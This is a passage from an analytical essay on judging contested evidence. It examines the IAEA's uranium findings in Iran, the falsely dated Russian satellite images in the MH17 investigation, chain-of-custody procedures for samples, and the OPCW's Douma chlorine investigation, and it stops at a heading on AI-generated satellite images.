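Physical measurements also need interpretation. In 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. The IAEA re-examined the figures in 2014 and decided that the difference was within the margin of error. By 2025 it was linking missing uranium to the four sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran replied that nothing was missing, because the material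 had been under IAEA seal since 2003.

### Iran's reply and the June 2025 finding

The Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran in Vienna (2025) responded that the agency's main conclusions came entirely from unsubstantiated Israeli documents and claims. It said the photographs of supposed neutron detectors at Marivan were not authentic. It did not deny that inspectors had found uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin but blamed sabotage, in effect saying that someone had planted them.

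Sabotage is possible, since the 2018 raid showed that Israeli agents could get into a Tehran warehouse. But the agency had matched particles at Turquzabad with uranium from the Tehran laboratory, so saboteurs would have needed material with the same signature. Iran said it had shown the agency signs of sabotage in May 2025, six years after the Turquzabad samples, and that supporting documents might follow. If Israel forged the documents and Iran is innocent, someone must also have planted uranium where inspectors would look. This makes Iran's account much less probable than it was when the dispute was only about documents.

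On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites (IAEA, 2025). The Board did not need to decide whether every document was authentic, because the unexplained uranium was enough to require answers from Iran. However, an innocent state could not explain material that someone else had planted. Iran also argued that the Board had closed the matter in December 2015, but the agency did not yet have the archive or the samples from the three sites at that time.

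Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States and Israel attacked it again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA warned that its lack of access to the bombed nuclear sites was a proliferation concern, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from nuclear watchdog* (2026). Iran called the agency's report a "tool of political pressure" and blamed the bombing for the gaps in inspections. Until inspectors can return to these sites and take new samples, governments will have to rely more on satellite images and intelligence from states that have fought Iran.

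## Russia's satellite images in the MH17 investigation

The dispute over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was about who shot down the airliner in July 2014, not about an arms control treaty. It is relevant to treaty verification because Russia presented satellite images as evidence against Ukraine. Investigators found that the dates on the images were false, and outside analysts found signs that someone had altered them.

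The aircraft was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July when a missile hit it over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died. The missile was a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft weapon that both Russia and Ukraine had.

### What the defence ministry showed

At a press conference on 21 July, Russia's defence ministry showed four satellite images that together suggested Ukraine had moved launchers into range, fired and left. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) described the images at the trial of four suspects.

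Two images showed a Ukrainian base north-west of Donetsk. A Buk launcher stood there in the image dated 14 July but was missing from the one dated 17 July, which implied that Ukraine had taken it away to use it. The other two showed a field south of the village of Zaroshchenske. One, labelled as taken on the morning of 17 July, showed two launchers in the field, and the other showed the field empty the next day. MH17 was within range of a Buk in that field, since a Buk can hit a target up to 36 kilometres away.

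The charge was plausible on its face because Ukraine had Buk launchers in the region. Dutch military intelligence found that their fixed positions were too far away, but launchers can be moved. At the same press conference, the ministry offered another explanation, saying that radar had detected a Ukrainian fighter near the airliner.

### Dating the images by the ground

Analysts can estimate when a satellite image was taken by comparing it with others whose dates are known. The most useful features are those that change only once, such as cleared bushes, which will not regrow within a fortnight. A truck is less useful because it can leave a car park and come back.

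Bellingcat (2015), an online research group, used this method in May 2015 and concluded that the ministry had falsified the dates. Investigators later checked its work against their own images and saw that the Russian images of the base showed trees and bushes that had been removed before 2 July. The satellite-tracking specialist Langbroek (2016) used vehicles in a car park to reach the same conclusion about the image dated 14 July. Before 2 July, one vehicle had shifted slightly and another had filled an empty space, but the Russian image showed the earlier arrangement.

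The European Space Agency (ESA) gave the investigators an image of the base from 17 July, which showed the launcher that Russia said had gone. The investigators ruled out a difference in timing between the images as the explanation. Bellingcat had also bought a commercial image taken within 36 minutes of the time on the Russian one, which suggests that the launcher had not left and returned that day. The launcher appeared in the same spot in several images between 30 May and 3 September, always with its upper part turned at 45 degrees. Close-up photographs showed damage and rusty tracks. Because the launcher didn't work, and separatists took over the base after Ukrainian forces abandoned it in early July, even a correctly dated image showing the launcher gone would have been poor evidence against Ukraine.

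A Google Earth image also conflicted with the Russian image of the field near Zaroshchenske, dated 17 July. It showed that by 16 July someone had ploughed or otherwise disturbed a piece of land that looked untouched in the Russian image. An image from 21 July showed no scorched ground or vehicle tracks, although a launch can set a dry field alight and a Buk launcher's heavy tracks mark soft soil.

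The second image is a clear picture of an empty field, but the Dutch meteorological institute found heavy cloud over the area on 18 July, so the image must have been taken on another day.

Langbroek also calculated that only one high-resolution Russian satellite, Resurs-P1, passed at the time given on the image of the two launchers. It passed well to the west and was never more than 57.5 degrees above the horizon as seen from the field, so the image should have shown the sides of the launchers. Instead, they seemed to have been photographed from almost directly above, and their shadows pointed slightly the wrong way. Langbroek warned that he was not a professional image interpreter and that each launcher was only a few pixels wide, so this mismatch is weaker evidence than the ploughed field. It could mean that someone had pasted in the launchers or that the whole image came from a different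 day.

Dating by ground features requires comparison images, which may not exist. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, a satellite records only 10% to 30% of the time, and many satellites pass over the same place at about the same hour. Clouds hide much of what they record. The investigators could not buy any image of the actual launch site taken on 17 July. Where good comparison images exist, the method could also expose a fully AI-generated image if it showed the ground as it looked on a day other than the one claimed.

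### Why specialists rejected error level analysis

Bellingcat also claimed that someone had edited the images in Photoshop. It based this claim partly on error level analysis, a method of detecting uneven compression.

The JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail, and further saves usually discard more. In error level analysis, an analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each part changes. An area pasted in later may have been saved fewer times, so it may change more than its surroundings. The analyst looks for patches that stand out on the map.

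Unedited pictures also produce uneven maps. Smooth areas such as cloud tend to change little, while sharp edges and lettering change more. The ministry's images were presentation slides with added labels, and repeated saving had removed much of the detail. An odd patch could therefore come from an inserted cloud or from an ordinary cloud in a poor copy.

Neal Krawetz, who created the website that Bellingcat used for the test, thought the test could not show whether the image was real or fake. It showed only that the image was low quality and that someone had added the labels last. The German image forensics specialist Jens Kriese told *Der Spiegel* that the method was subjective, and compared Bellingcat's analysis to reading tea leaves. Langbroek agreed with Bellingcat about the dates but thought the specialists' criticism deserved to be taken seriously.

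Bellingcat had argued that the contents of the image could not explain the difference between two areas. To support that claim, an analyst would need to know how often unaltered images of cloud and farmland show the same difference. Suppose that 90% of altered slides produce a suspicious pattern, but so do 75% of unaltered slides of the same quality. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so finding the pattern barely changes the odds that a slide was altered. By contrast, a genuine image from 17 July would almost never show bushes that had been cleared two weeks earlier.

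### The 2016 analysis

In July 2016 Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, tried again with better tools. They used Tungstène, a forensic software suite that an anonymous donor had provided, according to the Middlebury Institute's *CNS Experts Show Russian Images in MH17 Investigation Were Altered* (2016). They examined two slides, one of the base without its launcher and one of the two launchers in the field.

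Some of Tungstène's filters measure compression, as error level analysis does. Others map noise, the faint random variation in an image, or search for identical groups of pixels that might result from copying and pasting.

On the slide of the base, several filters separated the clouds from the ground. The group concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added the left-hand cloud and had probably altered the right-hand one. The only motive it could think of was to hide features that would reveal the image's true date.

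On the other slide, the noise around the launchers resembled the noise of the added labels more than the noise of the field. The launchers were also unusually sharp. But in the enlarged views beside the main image, the launchers looked unaltered, while the ground around them contained suspiciously similar pixels. Dill and colleagues said the resolution was too low to tell whether someone had pasted in the launchers or merely sharpened them. They still considered both slides worthless as evidence.

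The ministry had said that it blurred the field to hide how much detail its satellite could record. Blurring smooths away noise, so vehicles left unblurred could stand out from the field even in a genuine image. The finding about the launchers therefore shows that someone processed the image, but it is weak evidence of deception. The finding about the clouds is stronger evidence because hiding the satellite's resolution would not require adding a cloud.

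Krawetz rejected this analysis too. *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (2016), published by Consortium News, an American website critical of the Western account, reported that he called it "outright fraud". That seems unfair, since the group published the results of each filter, along with its own doubts, so that others with the software could repeat the work. But several filters measured related properties of the same degraded files, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

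The case against the images does not need any of this. The table leaves out every test based on compression or noise.

| Image and claimed date | What Russia said it showed | Remaining evidence | Is the date credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 14 July | Launcher present | Parked vehicles in an arrangement that ended before 2 July | No |
| Base, 17 July | Launcher gone | ESA's image from that day shows the launcher; bushes cleared before 2 July are still standing | No |
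| Field, 17 July | Two Ukrainian launchers | Land disturbed by 16 July looks untouched; the viewing angle seems wrong | No |
| Field, 18 July | Launchers gone | Heavy cloud that day | No |

All four dates are still false, but the claim that someone altered the images becomes less certain. Bellingcat dated the image of the base without its launcher to between 1 and 18 June, as DW reported, yet the launcher appeared in the same place in images from 30 May onwards. The published comparisons aren't enough to tell whether the launcher left and came back to exactly the same position, Bellingcat's date was slightly too late, or someone removed the launcher from the image.

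### What the investigators and the courts said

Russia could question the neutrality of the Joint Investigation Team, which the Dutch prosecutors coordinated, because Ukraine was a member. But much of the evidence against the images came from ESA, the Dutch meteorologists and commercial satellites. In June 2020 the prosecutors told the court that Russia was not acting in good faith, and that a party that falsifies evidence and keeps changing its story is a poor judge of other evidence.

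In 2014 Russian officials attributed radar signals to a fighter, but in 2016 they said the same signals came from MH17's wreckage. In November 2014 Russian state television broadcast a supposed satellite photograph of a fighter firing at the airliner. Five years later the channel's chief editor admitted that it was fake.

The Russian defence ministry also produced factory records in September 2018 as evidence that the missile had gone to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. The investigators had sent Russia the serial numbers from two recovered parts, but not the assembly date stamped on the engine casing, which was 15 December 1986. The Russian records gave 24 December. Withholding a detail is a good way to test a document, because a forger who has not seen the original object has to guess it. The nine-day difference could have a clerical explanation, so it does not prove forgery. More basically,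 the records covered only 1986 and 1987, so even if authentic, they could not show who had the missile in 2014.

On 17 November 2022, The Hague District Court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. In the court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges said that material from the Russian authorities had "repeatedly turned out to be forged or revealed clear signs of tampering". They were referring to Russian evidence in general, to explain why they gave little weight to an expert from Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk. The dated comparisons are therefore better evidence about the individual satellite images than the judgment is.

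The court also relied on dated satellite images to identify the real launch site, a field near Pervomaiskyi. Between 16 July and 20–21 July, a dark patch appeared in one corner of the field, along with tracks more than three metres wide, similar to those of a Buk launcher. Intercepted calls, phone-mast data, an eyewitness and photographs of a smoke trail pointed to the same place. Some of the accused had suggested that this evidence was fabricated. The judges found it "inconceivable" that anyone could have faked so much material of so many kinds so quickly without leaving a trace. Their argument is persuasive because a forger would have had to make the calls agree with the phone-mast data, the videos and the marks in the soil.

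Russia answered that the court had put politics before impartial justice. In a statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2022), it complained that the case relied on anonymous testimony and ignored the 2018 missile records, and that Ukraine had withheld radar data. But the prosecutors had examined the missile records in detail. Russia's complaint that the United States had withheld its satellite images was fairer. La Prensa Latina's *MH17 trial* reported that Washington had refused requests to share more of its data, citing security.

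In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found that Russia had breached its obligations under international air law. In July the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia was responsible for the downing of MH17, according to DutchNews.nl's *European rights court finds Russia responsible for MH17* (2025). The court found that either Russian forces or Russian-backed separatists had fired the missile. These rulings make the account Russia used the images to support untenable, but they do not show when the satellites took them.

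### What the original files would have settled

From October 2015 the investigators repeatedly asked Russia for the image files behind the slides. Russia had supplied only low-resolution copies. In March 2020, a week before the trial opened, Russia replied that it had not kept the images of the field because it discards any with more than 60% cloud cover. It put the cloud cover at up to 90% on 17 July and over 90% on 18 July.

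The reply does not strictly contradict the slides, because a mostly cloudy image can contain a clear gap. But the meteorologists had found heavy cloud over that area on 18 July. It is also hard to believe that a ministry would apply a routine deletion rule to images it had just shown the world as evidence about 298 deaths. Russia's reply did not mention the images of the base.

The original files could have answered several questions that the slides left open. An original normally covers more ground than a published extract, which gives investigators more fields, roads and vehicles to help date the image. The satellite's records would have given the exact time and viewing angle, so investigators wouldn't have had to infer them from a label that didn't specify a time zone. Specialists could have compared the image noise in the launchers with the noise in the field without the effects of blurring,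 labelling or compression, and checked whether the cloud was in the original.

The investigation shows how much more investigators can check when they have an original photograph rather than a copy. The man who photographed the smoke trail from his balcony in Torez gave a statement, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined his pictures, camera and memory card and found no sign of tampering. Meteorologists then checked the time of the pictures against the weather.

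Governments have reason to keep such files secret, since they reveal what a satellite can see, but a trusted outsider can sometimes inspect them privately. The United States gave the investigators a written statement that it had detected a missile launch about six kilometres south of Snizhne, and let a Dutch prosecutor check it against secret sources in Washington. The prosecutor said the sources supported the statement, but the prosecutor did not see all the underlying data, and the defence could not repeat the check. Russia could have offered a similar arrangement for its images.

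Even an original file would not have been conclusive on its own. Russia controlled the satellite and the archive, so it could have changed the date or edited the raw data before handing the file over, unless the satellite had digitally signed each file as it recorded it. But a forger would have had to make the pixels, orbit, shadows and surrounding countryside consistent with one another, and other countries' satellites were photographing the same ground.

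## Custody of physical samples and the Douma investigation

Investigators of the MH17 disaster had to ask Russia for the files behind its satellite images. Inspectors who collect a sample themselves do not depend on the accused state for their evidence. The IAEA and the OPCW also have procedures that make it very hard to swap or contaminate a sample once an inspector has collected it, but these do not protect against material that someone planted earlier. Syria has twice blamed its enemies for traces that implicated it, first uranium at a building Israel had bombed and later chlorine in the city of Douma.

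### From the clean room to the result

IAEA inspectors invented swipe sampling in Iraq in the 1990s, when bombing had left a nuclear facility too damaged for ordinary samples. They wiped cotton towels over the wreckage and found uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. At that sensitivity, dust from an inspector's sleeve could contaminate a sample and lead to a false accusation.

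Laboratory staff therefore pack the sampling kits in a clean room. Each kit holds six to ten cotton swipes, two pairs of gloves and a supply of bags, and it stays sealed until the inspectors reach the spot they want to sample. Inspectors normally work in pairs. One touches only the swipes, while the other handles the bags and writes the notes, which keeps hands that have touched doors and pens away from the swipes. Before they start, they also take control swipes from themselves to detect any uranium carried in from the last plant they visited.

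Each used swipe goes into its own bag, and a sealed outer bag protects the set on its way to Austria. Staff there replace the country and place with a code, so a scientist who wanted to help or harm a particular government would not know which swipe to falsify. After a first screening, the agency shares the samples among its own laboratory and a network that the IAEA puts at 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries. It includes control samples whose contents it knows, without telling the laboratories which they are. If a laboratory gets one of these wrong, the agency has reason to doubt its other results. The network has included laboratories in Russia, Brazil and the United States, so an accused state would find it hard to argue that all of them were hostile.

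The OPCW does more of this work in front of the accused state. When its inspectors collected samples in Douma, they sealed them and recorded the process in photographs and video while Syrian representatives watched. Staff at the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands later opened and divided the samples with Syria's permanent representative present, according to the OPCW (2018). A government that has watched both steps cannot easily claim that someone swapped the samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the government keep a portion of each sample for its own tests.

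Before opening a sample, staff check its code, description and seal number. They put portions into fresh containers and send them to at least two designated laboratories, which have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. Each shipment includes a positive control, which contains a known chemical added by staff, and a negative control without it. A laboratory that misses the chemical in the positive control may also have missed it in the real sample. Finding it in the negative control probably means there was contamination at the laboratory. When the shipment arrives, the laboratory checks the seals again against the custody form, which would expose a substitution in transit.

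### What custody cannot rule out

Suppose a guilty state's site always tests positive, while at an innocent state's site there is a 1% chance that someone planted the chemical before the inspection and a 2% chance that contamination or tampering afterwards produces a false positive. A positive test then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.03, or about 33. Perfect custody would remove the 2% and raise the ratio to 100. To raise it further, investigators would need evidence about how the chemical reached the site.

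Inspectors faced that problem at Al Kibar in eastern Syria, where Israel bombed a large building in September 2007. American officials said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the wreckage, put up a new building, and let the IAEA visit once, in June 2008. The inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles.

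Syria's explanation had some basis, since some armies use uranium in munitions. But they use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains less of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. The IAEA reported in February 2009 that the isotopes, chemistry and shape of the particles did not match munitions, and it considered Syria's account unlikely. This does not rule out deliberate planting, because a saboteur could have chosen natural uranium, but Syria controlled the site for the nine months before the visit. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

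In 2024 Syria allowed inspectors to take samples at three other places that might have been connected with Al Kibar. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in September 2025 that one of them also had many particles of processed natural uranium. Missiles fired at Al Kibar could not have left them there. Iran's claim that saboteurs put uranium at its undeclared sites is harder to test this way, because Iran does not specify a source whose composition anyone could check.

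### Khan Shaykhun: samples that other people collected

Inspectors sometimes cannot reach the site. On 4 April 2017 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-west Syria, died with symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning. The OPCW considered a visit too dangerous. Its team relied on soil and other material that people had collected in the town, so custody began only when the team received it. Russia attacked the investigation for this reason, and it was right that sealing a sample cannot show what happened to it beforehand.

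The OPCW generally addresses this weakness by looking for photographs, video and testimony that support a sample's history. At Khan Shaykhun it also had two better kinds of evidence. First, its staff attended autopsies of victims in Turkey and obtained samples from the bodies, in which laboratories found signs of exposure to sarin or a similar substance. Planting a chemical in a crater is far easier than producing signs of poisoning in a person's blood and organs, although blood cannot show where the person was exposed or who did it. Second, Syria handed over samples that it said came from the town. These also contained sarin, and a rebel group that had contaminated its own samples would have had no control over Syria's.

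A joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations then compared impurities in the sarin with those in Syria's old stockpile. They matched, which helped persuade the team in October 2017 that the Syrian government was responsible. The team also reported that hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack. It did not establish whether this anomaly was due to staging or to poor record-keeping in an emergency. Clerks writing down times from memory could easily have made such mistakes, but the team's case would have been stronger if it had investigated.

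### Two weeks before the first sample in Douma

Douma was the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, when reports of a chemical attack spread on the evening of 7 April 2018. Two yellow gas cylinders became the main evidence. One lay on a roof terrace with its nose in a hole in the concrete, above flats where videos showed many dead. The other lay on a bed in a room with a large hole in its ceiling, in an empty building about 400 metres away.

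The next morning, the rebels agreed to surrender, and Russian military police were patrolling the city by 12 April. The OPCW's full fact-finding team was in Damascus by 15 April but could not enter Douma for almost a week. Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines and hidden fighters, and the UN's security department shared their assessment. On 18 April, attackers with guns and a grenade struck a UN security team visiting the building with the roof cylinder. Inspectors first reached that building on 21 April, 14 days after the alleged attack, and the bedroom four days later.

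Both sides had therefore had a chance to change the scene. Anyone faking evidence against Syria would have had to do most of the work in the first few days, before Syria's ally took control of the area. After that, the greater danger was that someone would remove evidence. The inspectors asked to enter a ground-floor flat where videos had shown bodies. The front door was off its hinges in those videos, but someone had since put a door back up and locked it. The Syrian representatives said they had no authority to force it open.

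In its interim report of July 2018, the OPCW said its team had obtained over 100 samples. al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018) gave the exact number as 129, of which laboratories had tested 29, although the OPCW said it had selected 31 for the first round of testing. Inspectors collected some samples in Douma under the full custody procedure, but witnesses carried others to a neighbouring country, where a second team took custody of them. That team also supervised the drawing of blood from people who said they had been exposed.

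The first tests found no nerve agent but did find chlorinated organic chemicals at both sites, which the OPCW said it was still assessing. In March 2019 the fact-finding team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, as a weapon.

### The staging claim and the inspectors' dissent

Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in rebel areas, had staged the attack with Western support. They alleged that people had faked symptoms, brought in bodies from elsewhere, put the cylinders in place and splashed the rooms with bleach. Russia took witnesses from Douma to The Hague in April 2018 to deny that there had been an attack.

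The dispute later narrowed. In a May 2019 paper, Russia said it did not contest that the cylinders might have contained chlorine, and in 2021 Syria called them "two chlorine cylinders". After that, the main disagreement was over how the cylinders had reached the two buildings.

Some of the doubts came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked "Engineering Assessment" by the inspector Ian Henderson, who thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Later that year WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector, who had worked on the first draft of the interim report, complained that managers had rewritten it misleadingly. WikiLeaks also published minutes of a June 2018 meeting at which toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

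The email can be checked against the rewritten draft, the OPCW's unpublished *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018). The draft's conclusions refer to "high levels" of chlorinated chemicals and state that there was enough evidence to determine that chlorine or a similar chemical "was likely released from cylinders". The inspector objected that most of the chemicals were present only in traces, and that bleach could also have produced them. Both of the draft's statements are missing from the summary of the interim report that the OPCW published in July. The OPCW had therefore become more cautious on these points, which makes a cover-up less plausible. But the inspector was right that the evidence available in June could not yet distinguish chlorine gas from bleach.

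The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team and had played only a minor supporting role, that the other inspector had never left the command post in Damascus, and that most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. He said the two inspectors could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Arias explained why they might have lacked information, but not what was wrong with their arguments. The OPCW has also kept confidential the three engineering studies that its fact-finding team commissioned, which made it harder for outsiders to judge who was right.

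The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team gave the detailed answer in January 2023. Syria refused to let the team visit. The team used 66 witness statements, including 27 it had taken itself, and data on 70 samples, two of them newly analysed. It could no longer examine the cylinders. Syria had moved them to what it called a secure location in 2018, and later reported that an airstrike had destroyed them in June 2021. The OPCW had tagged both cylinders, but tags and photographs are a poor substitute for physical evidence when the accused state has custody of it.

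### Could bleach have left the same traces?

Chlorine gas disappears within hours because it reacts with almost everything around it, so investigators look for the compounds it leaves behind. Concrete, cloth and wood contain or release phenols, simple organic molecules to which chlorine atoms can attach one after another. Bleach can attach up to three, producing trichlorophenol. A fourth is much harder to add, and the investigators' chemist found no scientific record of bleach doing it. Tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms, therefore indicates concentrated chlorine gas.

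Some wood preservatives also contain tetrachlorophenol, but as a minor ingredient alongside pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories did not find. Conifer wood provides another marker, because chlorine gas turns one of its resins into bornyl chloride while also forming trichlorophenol. No other single chemical is known to produce both compounds.

| Sample | Who collected it | Important finding | Weakness |
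|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete from the room under the roof cylinder | A third party, 8 April | Tetrachlorophenol | The OPCW had to reconstruct its custody up to 24 July |
| Wooden support of a water tank in the same building's basement | Inspectors, 21 April | Bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol | Only one laboratory reported them in the 2018 results |
| Pillow cover from the bed | Inspectors, 25 April | Tetrachlorophenol | Only one laboratory reported it in the 2018 results |
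| Wood from the bed under the cylinder | Inspectors, 25 April | Bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol | Both laboratories found the first, but only one the second |
| Pieces of timber from the room under the roof cylinder | Apparently a witness | Trichlorophenol | Bleach could also produce it |

The timber shows why a sample's provenance should stay attached to it. The 2023 report lists the timber among the wood that the fact-finding team collected, but the OPCW's unpublished draft marks pieces of timber with the same code as coming from witnesses. This seems to be a mistake in the later report, and it matters a little because the investigators used wood from that room to argue that the gas had been densest near the cylinder and near the floor. The conclusion that chlorine gas was present does not depend on the timber, since inspectors collected the bed wood and the water-tank support themselves.

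One laboratory also tested how much chlorine each piece of wood had been exposed to. It treated small portions with concentrated chlorine and measured how much more trichlorophenol formed. Heavily exposed wood had little unreacted material left, so its trichlorophenol rose only fivefold, compared with a hundredfold in the least exposed samples. Wood near the floor had received more chlorine than wood about two metres up, as expected of a gas 2.5 times as heavy as air. A control sample of concrete from 20 metres down the street had no reportable chlorinated phenols, which counts against general contamination of the area.

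Faking this pattern with bleach would have been very difficult, because someone would have had to apply different strengths in different places without knowing what the inspectors would sample. To imitate the marker in the conifer wood, they would have had to treat the wood with acid and bleach in separate stages, rinsing in between. Scientists did not know about the combined marker before the Douma investigation, which is good evidence against a planned imitation, but also means chemists have had little experience of where else the marker might appear.

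Someone staging an attack could have avoided all these difficulties by releasing real chlorine. The OPCW's chemical results rule out a fake made with household bleach, but they would look much the same whether the cylinder fell from a helicopter or someone carried it up the stairs and opened it. The rebels may have had chlorine. Inspectors saw another yellow cylinder at a warehouse in Douma, without the fins and metal frame of the other two. Syria said it contained chlorine, but for safety reasons the inspectors did not sample it. They found signs that the warehouse had been used to make explosives, but none that it had been used to make chemical weapons.

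### The victims and the gas

The investigators named 43 people who died in the building with the cylinder on its roof, 19 of them children. They gave anonymised accounts from 55 people, along with videos and photographs, to a toxicologist who had not worked on the case. The toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a rapid release of a large dose of chlorine.

Individual symptoms were much less conclusive. Breathing trouble and foam at the mouth have several causes, and dust from the bombing could explain some of the milder cases. Investigators saw constricted pupils in some of the dead, which are more typical of nerve agents, but neither the blood nor the environmental samples contained a nerve agent. In 2018 the OPCW considered exhuming bodies and told Syria that it intended to, but five years later its investigators still had to judge the deaths from images and testimony.

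The speed of the deaths had troubled the dissenters, because fluid in the lungs can take hours to develop after exposure to chlorine and people normally flee from its smell. The investigators answered that this delay applies to low concentrations. At 25 to 50 parts per million, fluid builds up over three or four hours, while above 400 parts per million people die within minutes. The investigators estimated that the concentration in the building was at least 1,000 parts per million.

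So few people escaped because, according to two independent computer models, the gas spread too quickly. Chlorine from the roof would have cut off the way out of the third-floor flats in about 20 seconds and the second-floor flats in about a minute, and reached a lethal concentration on all floors within three minutes. Residents sheltering in the basement from bombs had also learned to go upstairs in a chemical attack because chlorine sinks, but here that would have taken them towards its source. Most of the dead lay on the first and second floors and on the stairs.

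This explanation fits the evidence well, but the models assumed that the gas came from the roof cylinder, so their agreement with the victims' positions cannot show how the cylinder got there. That agreement does make it less likely that someone brought in bodies. Witnesses did not report, and the verified images did not show, the wounds expected on people killed by bombing. Rescuers were carrying out stiff bodies in the early hours of 8 April, so the investigators inferred that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That rules out bodies from previous days, but not people who had died earlier on 7 April.

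### Did the cylinders fall or did someone place them?

The highest building next to the bedroom site rose at most 16 metres above the site's roof. Ignoring air resistance, a cylinder dropped from there would have landed at about 18 metres per second (the square root of 2gh, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and h is the height of the fall). In the investigators' simulations, a cylinder had to hit the concrete at 50 metres per second or more to break through, which corresponds to a fall of about 130 metres. An impact at 50 metres per second delivers about eight times as much energy as one at 18, because energy rises with the square of speed. Specialists also dropped replica cylinders 16 metres onto a copy of the roof, and the replicas did not break through.

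That left an aircraft or people carrying the cylinders up the stairs. Henderson had three main arguments for placement:

- **The roof cylinder should have gone right through.** Henderson's calculation assumed a fall of at least 500 metres. The investigators' experts replied that it gave no reason for this minimum, and that the result showed only that the cylinder had fallen from lower down. Their own estimate was about 175 metres if it hit the terrace directly.
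- **The bedroom cylinder did not fit through the hole with its valve intact.** The experts put the cylinder and its frame at 167.5 centimetres long, and the hole measured 166. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the frame, shortening the whole assembly to about 150 centimetres.
- **The cylinder could not have ended up on the bed, which was not under the hole.** The experts proposed that it turned over after breaking the ceiling, bounced off the floor and landed on the bed.

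The first two replies are convincing. The third is weaker because the experts showed only that such a bounce was possible. Their simulations of the fall have a similar limitation. They ran almost 80,000 trajectories and found that a cylinder released at 101 degrees could land flat, as in the bedroom, while one released at 105 degrees would land nose first, as on the roof. If such a small change can produce either result, matching the observed landings only modestly supports a helicopter drop.

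Russia argued that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over settlements, for fear of ground fire. This conflicts with a helicopter drop at the bedroom site, where a fall from about 1,000 metres or more would have damaged the floor. The investigators answered that the attack took place after sunset and that these helicopters could fly that low, although their first report had suggested 4,000 metres as a safer altitude by day. Flight records might have settled the point, but neither Syria nor Russia supplied any.

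The physical marks are better evidence than the simulations. The steel bars in the terrace bent inwards, and the paint on the roof cylinder carried a grid pattern that matched a metal mesh on the terrace. The scratches on a cylinder brought from an earlier attack would not have matched the mesh on this roof. Each cylinder with its frame weighed nearly 300 kilograms when full. People staging the attack would have had to carry two of them up several flights of stairs under heavy shelling, choose or make suitable holes, and release enough chlorine to kill dozens of their neighbours, without leaving a photograph or a credible witness.

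Records of aircraft movements were further evidence that the attack came from a helicopter. Observers logged five Mi-8 or Mi-17 transport helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23, and five over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38, when witnesses said the attack took place. The flight from Dumayr takes at least eight minutes. The investigators did not publish the source of these observations, so outsiders cannot assess it. They did not rely on an alleged transcript of a helicopter crew's radio traffic because its time did not match that of the attack.

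Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the elite Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders. They could not establish whether there had been one helicopter or two, or who had given the order. The marks on the roof, the chemistry and the weight of the cylinders make staging very improbable, although parts of the bedroom reconstruction remain speculative.

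### After the fall of Assad

In January 2025, a month after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell, three medical workers who had treated patients in Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressured them to give international investigators false testimony denying the attack. Their accounts may explain a pattern inspectors noticed in 2018. In the OPCW's unpublished draft, the 34 people interviewed by then fell into two groups with distinct stories, one interviewed in Damascus and the other abroad. The 2023 investigators had also received reliable reports of threats against medical staff.

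Retractions deserve some caution, as with the American airmen who withdrew their confessions after the Korean War. The medics changed their account when Syria's new rulers had good reason to welcome evidence against Assad. But the new account agrees with the samples and the marks on the roof, which do not depend on what anyone said under pressure.

OPCW teams began visiting Syria's former chemical weapons sites in March 2025. For Douma, the most useful discovery would be the flight and loading records from Dumayr for 7 April 2018. Investigators would need to establish who had held those records since the government collapsed, and compare them with the take-off times already documented.

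## AI-generated satellite images

OPCW inspectors waited two weeks to reach the first building in Douma. In the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, outsiders had to judge much of the damage to military bases from satellite images alone. Fake images spread online while the main American suppliers delayed or withheld real ones.

### A radar in the wrong country

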